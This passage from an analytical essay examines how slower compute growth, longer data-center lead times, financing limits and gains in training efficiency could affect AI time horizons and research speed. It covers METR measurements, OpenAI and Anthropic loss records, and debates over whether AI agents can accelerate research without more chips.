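| Time to go from two hours to a working month | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |

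### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The slope should be the same for different families of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They measured Llama on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

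A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, using the formula from the Chinchilla study. With this change, the fit explained 94.9% of the variation.

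This is decent evidence over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. A curve that flattens at the top fits even better, at 0.972. If the flattening is real, each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain, and a slowdown causes a longer delay, which for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

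The test also covers only half of the model. It compares AI models that use the same algorithms, so it can't show whether slower growth in compute for experiments would slow algorithmic progress. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, nearly half of the predicted effect depends on that untested link. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 9.4 months instead of the predicted 14.

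### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 continues at the rate projected for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its previous rate until 2028, after which growth slows.

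| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive one year late, and one due three years later would arrive three years late. Models can complete only shorter tasks at 80% reliability, so they have further to go before they can complete month-long tasks that reliably.

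The delays in the forecast are longer than they would be if the growth rate of compute only halved. A slowdown that starts around 2028 would move a milestone from 2029 to 2033 only if growth fell to roughly a quarter or a third of its old rate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the last years of a spending plan that OpenAI can revise at any time.

### Researchers, AI agents and runaway progress

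In the model, better algorithms come only from experiments, although researchers also have to think of the experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues included OpenAI's staff, which had been growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including researchers changes the result little because their number grows much more slowly than compute.

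AI agents can increase the supply of research labor much faster. If labor has two-thirds of the weight in research in the same equations, and compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to compensate. That may be possible. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But those numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging their own productivity.

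Researchers at OpenAI value agents as well as chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher asked said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. Few would accept that trade if only compute for experiments mattered.

The model also rules out a runaway, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. A small extension of the equations gives a condition for one. Suppose AI agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling *A* doubles the number of agents those chips can run. If α is labor's weight in research, progress accelerates only if

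α × (λ ÷ β) > 1

With the estimates above, the left side is 0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64, so each doubling of *A* would take longer than the last. The agents also run on chips, so slower growth in compute would slow the growth of AI labor too. But the estimates are rough, and the true figure could be above 1, partly because better algorithms make agents smarter as well as cheaper to run. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until a runaway begins, if one ever does.

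Progress already seems less closely tied to compute than it was. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it attributes most of the speedup by October 2026 to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

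Others explain the speedup differently. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic got a one-time boost from training models to reason, as OpenAI had a year earlier. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speedup to faster growth in spending and other inputs, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If those inputs include compute for experiments, the speedup fits the model more easily.

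### Measured time horizons since the forecast

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend the model starts from. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. Doubling every 89 days is 17-fold growth a year. OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so for the model to explain this faster growth, R&D compute would also have to grow about 17-fold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that the share used for R&D fell.

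Part of the fast growth may come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. But growth stayed fast after models passed 30 minutes. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later.

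Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The length of task that models can complete at 50% reliability was 12 hours in February 2026, and fewer than four doublings would bring it to a working month. Those doublings would take until spring 2028 at seven months each, or until early 2027 at 89 days each. Models could therefore reach one-month tasks before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan starts. The long delays would then apply only to longer tasks and higher reliability.

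These dates depend on measurements that could be quite inaccurate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that size would shift a milestone by about 8 months at the old growth rate, or about 17 months if growth has halved.

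AI agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on nine-minute tasks, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The gap is smaller at 50% reliability. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

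The two kinds of data partly agree on the pace. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a better rate than in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could do at that success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues that growth at 80% reliability has been much slower than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If so, compute growth could slow while reliable month-long work is still many doublings away, since going from 16 minutes to a working month takes more than nine.

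In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving exponentially in some areas but were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon of one month would be little evidence that a model can choose a good research direction.

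None of this tests the model's main prediction, since OpenAI's compute growth hasn't slowed yet. But the 2026 data show that progress can speed up without a matching increase in compute, which makes exact proportionality doubtful. If AI agents keep making research more productive, slower compute growth would probably still slow progress, but by less than the model predicts.

### Longer lead times

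One reason to expect slower compute growth is that bigger projects take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time from planning to deployment for different levels of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
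| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Investors are unlikely to commit trillions of dollars at once. They pay for one stage and see how much money the resulting models make before deciding on the next, so longer stages make them wait longer for that evidence.

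OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay the cluster to around 2035. That estimate depends on letting the delays accumulate. Reaching a trillion dollars takes just under two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032.

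Developers can shorten some of these times, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days. They can also apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value without waiting for sales. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be half as large as it estimates.

So far, OpenAI's compute spending has sped up. It committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the year before. But the chip plants and power equipment it will need around 2030 have some of the longest lead times, so its compute growth could still slow.

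### The frontier developers' share of the world's compute

The leading developers have also been increasing their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on forever. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation.

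Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) models a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. If the world's total grew only 2.7-fold a year, as newly installed compute did in 2025, they would need all of it after about four years, around the start of 2030, to keep quadrupling.

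Their growth would have to fall to the world's rate before then. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, slowing growth from fourfold to 2.7-fold lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to about 9.8. This slowdown is much milder than the one in OpenAI's spending plan.

Developers can put off the slowdown a little by moving chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so if it stopped serving customers altogether, it could only double its R&D compute. That equals six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, and the company would lose most of its revenue.

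### Paying for the chips

Once the leading developers run out of other companies' chips to take over, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI expects this spending to be about $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of the world's economic output.

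Finance could become a limit sooner. Capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the buildout, and it has been growing about 70% a year. If it starts at 80% of a company's profits and keeps growing at that rate while profits grow 20% a year, it will reach 113% of profits after one year and 161% after two.

Operating profit somewhat understates the cash these companies have, because it subtracts depreciation on equipment they have already paid for. Still, they would soon have to borrow or sell shares to continue at that pace, and compute growth would then depend on how much lenders and shareholders believe in AI.

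Revenue could ease the problem. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. It spent about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, an annual rate of $24 billion. If AI companies can keep earning more than their chips cost, investors have a good reason to pay for more. But the cloud companies must order chips and buildings years before they know whether that revenue will last.

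### Why progress would continue

Computing power keeps growing for years even if spending on chips stops growing. Suppose the world's stock of chips has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3. If companies spend the same amount the next year on chips that provide 30% more computing power per dollar, they add 2.6 units, for a total of 5.6. The table continues this for two more years and applies the model's rule, assuming that tripling compute each year corresponds to a seven-month doubling time. The calculation ignores chips wearing out.

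| Year of flat spending | Total compute | Growth over the year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.6 | 1.9 times | 12 months |
| Second | 9.0 | 1.6 times | 16 months |
| Third | 13.4 | 1.5 times | 19 months |

Over the three years, time horizon grows about fivefold, whereas it would have grown 35-fold on the old trend. Even with this severe slowdown, an agent that could do one-day tasks at the start could do one-week tasks by the end.

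Progress wouldn't stop immediately even if compute stopped growing. With *E* fixed, A^β grows by the same amount every year under the second equation, so algorithms keep improving, but each doubling in quality takes longer than the last.

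## The 2026 gains in training efficiency

Better methods can partly offset a shortage of chips and power because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers call this *algorithmic efficiency*. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold every year, it falls 36-fold in two years. A cluster that once took 100 days to train a model could then train an equally good one in under three days, or spend the full 100 days on a run that would have needed 36 times as many chips with the old methods. A developer that kept the old methods and quadrupled its compute every year would gain only a factor of 16 in those two years.

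If training efficiency is improving this fast, and would keep improving at that rate without new chips, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow AI progress but not stop it. Both conditions are disputed.

### How fast efficiency improves

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues put them on one scale by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and fitting this curve to published results:

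expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and *s* sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Putting every model on the same scale made it possible to estimate how much less training compute later models needed to reach a given capability.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three earlier, lower estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices and got about threefold a year.

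A direct experiment gives an even lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

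| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Gain on a fixed cluster after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Compute for a fixed level of performance | 2.8 | 8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open models | about 3 | 9 |
| Amodei | Informed guess | about 4 | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many benchmarks | about 6 | 36 |

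The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han studied only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect later training, which has improved a great deal since 2024. But benchmark scores can overstate the training efficiency of a model that learned from a stronger model's answers, because the count of its compute leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

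Patel and Han also trained on at most 10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute in a frontier run. They point out that careful data selection may help large models less, because a large model can learn from mediocre text too. Better designs may help large models more, since much of that work went into making huge runs possible. The small-scale figure is therefore probably too low for the frontier, but the sixfold figure is also uncertain.

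### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

The best-known efficiency gains came from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 FLOP rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a twelfth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 matched or beat that model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Each token passed through only some of V3's parameters. Using all of them would have taken 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressed the intermediate results that the model stores for attention.

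DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million by pricing 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That figure covers only the final training run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and earlier models.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 with *reinforcement learning* (RL). In RL, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

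Satya Nadella of Microsoft drew the opposite conclusion and cited the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many more uses for the cheaper power. Similarly, if the compute per AI task falls to a sixth, total compute still rises when people run more than six times as many tasks.

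Amodei made a similar argument about training. He thought V3 was roughly on the existing trend, and that companies would spend any savings on smarter models because those are worth much more. A company that can train last year's model for a sixth of the cost usually has little reason to settle for that model while its competitors train better ones.

Demand for chips kept growing. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. This shows that a large and widely copied gain in efficiency didn't reduce the industry's demand for chips and power, though it may not have caused the growth, since companies had planned large data centers before DeepSeek's releases.

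### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 on OpenAI code that the models had not trained on. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages of training.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and one of 10% gives 2.3. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in the test.

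A model's loss can be converted back into the typical probability it assigned to the correct token. This probability was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761. An unreleased model from November reaches 48%, with a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at METR, fitted two straight lines to the dozen or so models in the record, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

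The difference in pace matters because OpenAI expects powerful new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from GPT-6.2 Astra would take five or six months at the 2026 pace and about three or four years at the old pace.

Some of the acceleration is a recovery from an unusually slow period. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI got most of its progress in those years from training after pretraining. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, only about twice the earlier rate.

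The measurement may exaggerate the change a little. OpenAI switched to a larger set of tokens with GPT-4o. Larger tokens contain more text and are harder to predict, so the switch may have hidden some progress before 2026, but it can't easily explain the drop in 2026, long afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 base model on the same test and with the same tokens, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So at least one other developer has reached the range that OpenAI entered in 2026.

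### What the loss can't tell

A bigger training run also lowers the loss, so a falling loss doesn't show that training became more efficient. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. It hasn't published the training compute of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help a lot in separating the two.

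Nobody can convert the loss into a multiple of compute either, because some of the loss can't be removed and OpenAI doesn't know how much. No model can predict every token of a programmer's code. Under the old scaling law, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the removable loss. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.761 would then take about 34 times the compute if the loss could fall to zero, but about 7,500 times if it could fall only to 0.5.

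The loss also doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. The next table pairs OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
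| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from RL. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a much lower score.

Capabilities and pretraining loss have also started improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen several times faster, but METR found no comparable jump in the index, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI progress has sped up sevenfold.

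### Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, Anthropic released better evidence on efficiency. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who also worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's loss record in reply to OpenAI's (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) states that the compute figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

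A run of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth the size of the worked example in the first section, so it would need about 29,000 H100-class chips and 40 MW for 100 days. xAI used about five times as much compute to train Grok 4 in 2025. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model as good as Grok 4 would have taken about 8 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2026. Anthropic beat that rate if it trained a model stronger than Grok 4 with less than 10^26 FLOP, though xAI may have trained Grok 4 inefficiently.

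The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that the statement is consistent with larger runs for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest released model, so the best models may still need more than 10^26 FLOP.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

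This doesn't mean that Anthropic needs few chips. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and RL. Final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so making those runs more efficient could have saved at most about a tenth of the total. More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but developers tend to respond by running more experiments.

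A shortage of chips or power would therefore be unlikely to stop a company like Anthropic from training its next model, but it could slow the research that makes such small runs possible.

### Can AI agents do research without more chips?

AI agents now do part of that research. They can write code and propose ideas far faster than people, but testing an idea may still take weeks on thousands of chips. If agents took over all the research while the supply of chips stayed fixed, progress might accelerate anyway, or the agents might spend most of their time waiting for results.

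Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the time-horizon model, and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used a standard formula from economics, in which research output depends on compute and labor:

output = (w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × labor^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here *w* is the weight of compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra labor can make up for missing compute without limit, but if σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however much labor a company adds.

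The table shows how much faster research would go if AI multiplied the supply of labor while compute stayed fixed, with equal weights for the two inputs.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times faster | 35 times faster | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times faster | 10 times faster | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times faster | 3.7 times faster | 5 times faster |
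| 0 | No faster | No faster | No faster |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at about 2.6, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, which indicates that the two are good substitutes.

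The other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute and assumes that a useful experiment has to be about as large as a frontier training run. Frontier runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, yet the number of experiments per researcher hardly changed in response. The elasticity in this version was about zero, which would mean that AI labor alone can't speed up research at all.

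The same data thus support opposite forecasts, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The right forecast is probably between the two, since developers test most ideas on small models and then check the promising ones at larger scale. The dataset is also small for this kind of estimate, covering four companies over ten years.

Kaplan's disclosure makes the pessimistic version somewhat less worrying. If frontier runs stay near 10^26 FLOP while companies keep buying chips, each company can run more full-size experiments every year. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running at 40% of their top speed, could complete about a hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 10,000 runs a hundredth of that size. That is plenty for a few hundred researchers, but not enough for a million AI agents to each test an idea.

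### Ideas that work only at large scale

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI and among the main skeptics, argued that the number of researchers and the compute for experiments grew together, so past progress can't show that more researchers would have been enough without more compute. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson made the related argument that some of the most valuable ideas, including the transformer, pay off mainly in large training runs. A company without enough compute might never find out that such an idea works.

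*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) supports the skeptics. It examines the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The paper's small-scale tests and survey of other work accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more in larger training runs, above all the move from older networks to transformers. Much of the improvement therefore depended on growing compute.

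Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is more optimistic about research on a fixed stock of chips. In 2025 he argued that ordinary economic estimates of the elasticity implausibly imply that even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could speed up progress only severalfold. In his view, better researchers would choose more informative experiments, stop failures early and learn more from small models. Efficiency gains would also allow more experiments on the same chips. He added that progress had not slowed even though companies' capacity for near-frontier experiments had not grown much. He expected compute to limit an acceleration mainly in its later stages.

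In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (November 2026) accepts that scale-dependent efficiency gains weaken the case for runaway progress without new chips, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their gains every few months. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in one of 10^25, so its advantage grows by about 29% for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute quadruples every year, it grows only 1.4-fold in three months, raising the method's advantage by just 4%. A company whose compute had stopped growing would therefore still get almost all of a gain measured over three months.

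This addresses a measurement problem better than it addresses Josephson's worry about discovery. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep the gains it had already found, but it could still miss ideas that only become useful at ten or a hundred times its scale. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data that would show how large the effect is.

### Evidence from Anthropic and small training runs

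METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a test. METR estimates that progress there has about doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI may account for 80% of the speedup, although METR calls that figure uncertain (stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether it properly covered compute for experiments.

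Anthropic's loss record gives some independent support. Its pretraining loss fell by about 0.02 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, and by November 2026 an unreleased model had lowered it at about twice that rate. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so their numbers aren't comparable. The faster fall counts against nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic sped up by learning to train models to reason, because that training happens after pretraining and doesn't change the pretraining loss. It could have helped indirectly, though, if Anthropic used reasoning models to write better pretraining data.

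METR concluded that AI still can't make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Much of its help so far is with code. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this that coding agents make its researchers more than twice as productive (METR's *Notes*). His estimate rests on standard economic assumptions, and the researchers' job includes more than writing code.

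Most public evidence from outside the companies comes from tiny models. METR (2026) studied a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, and the time fell from 45 minutes to under two. Agents could run such experiments all day on very little hardware. But the model has only 124 million parameters, and METR warns that what helps at that size may not help a model a thousand times larger. The list of records also leaves out the ideas that failed.

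If better data accounts for most of the progress in pretraining, as Patel and Han's results suggest, data is a more promising target for the agents. They can filter or rewrite a dataset, train a small model on it and measure the result, all with modest compute. They would still need a large run to confirm that the improvement carries over to a frontier model.

DeepSeek's engineers, who have some of the most efficient methods in the industry, still lose some research time to a shortage of chips.
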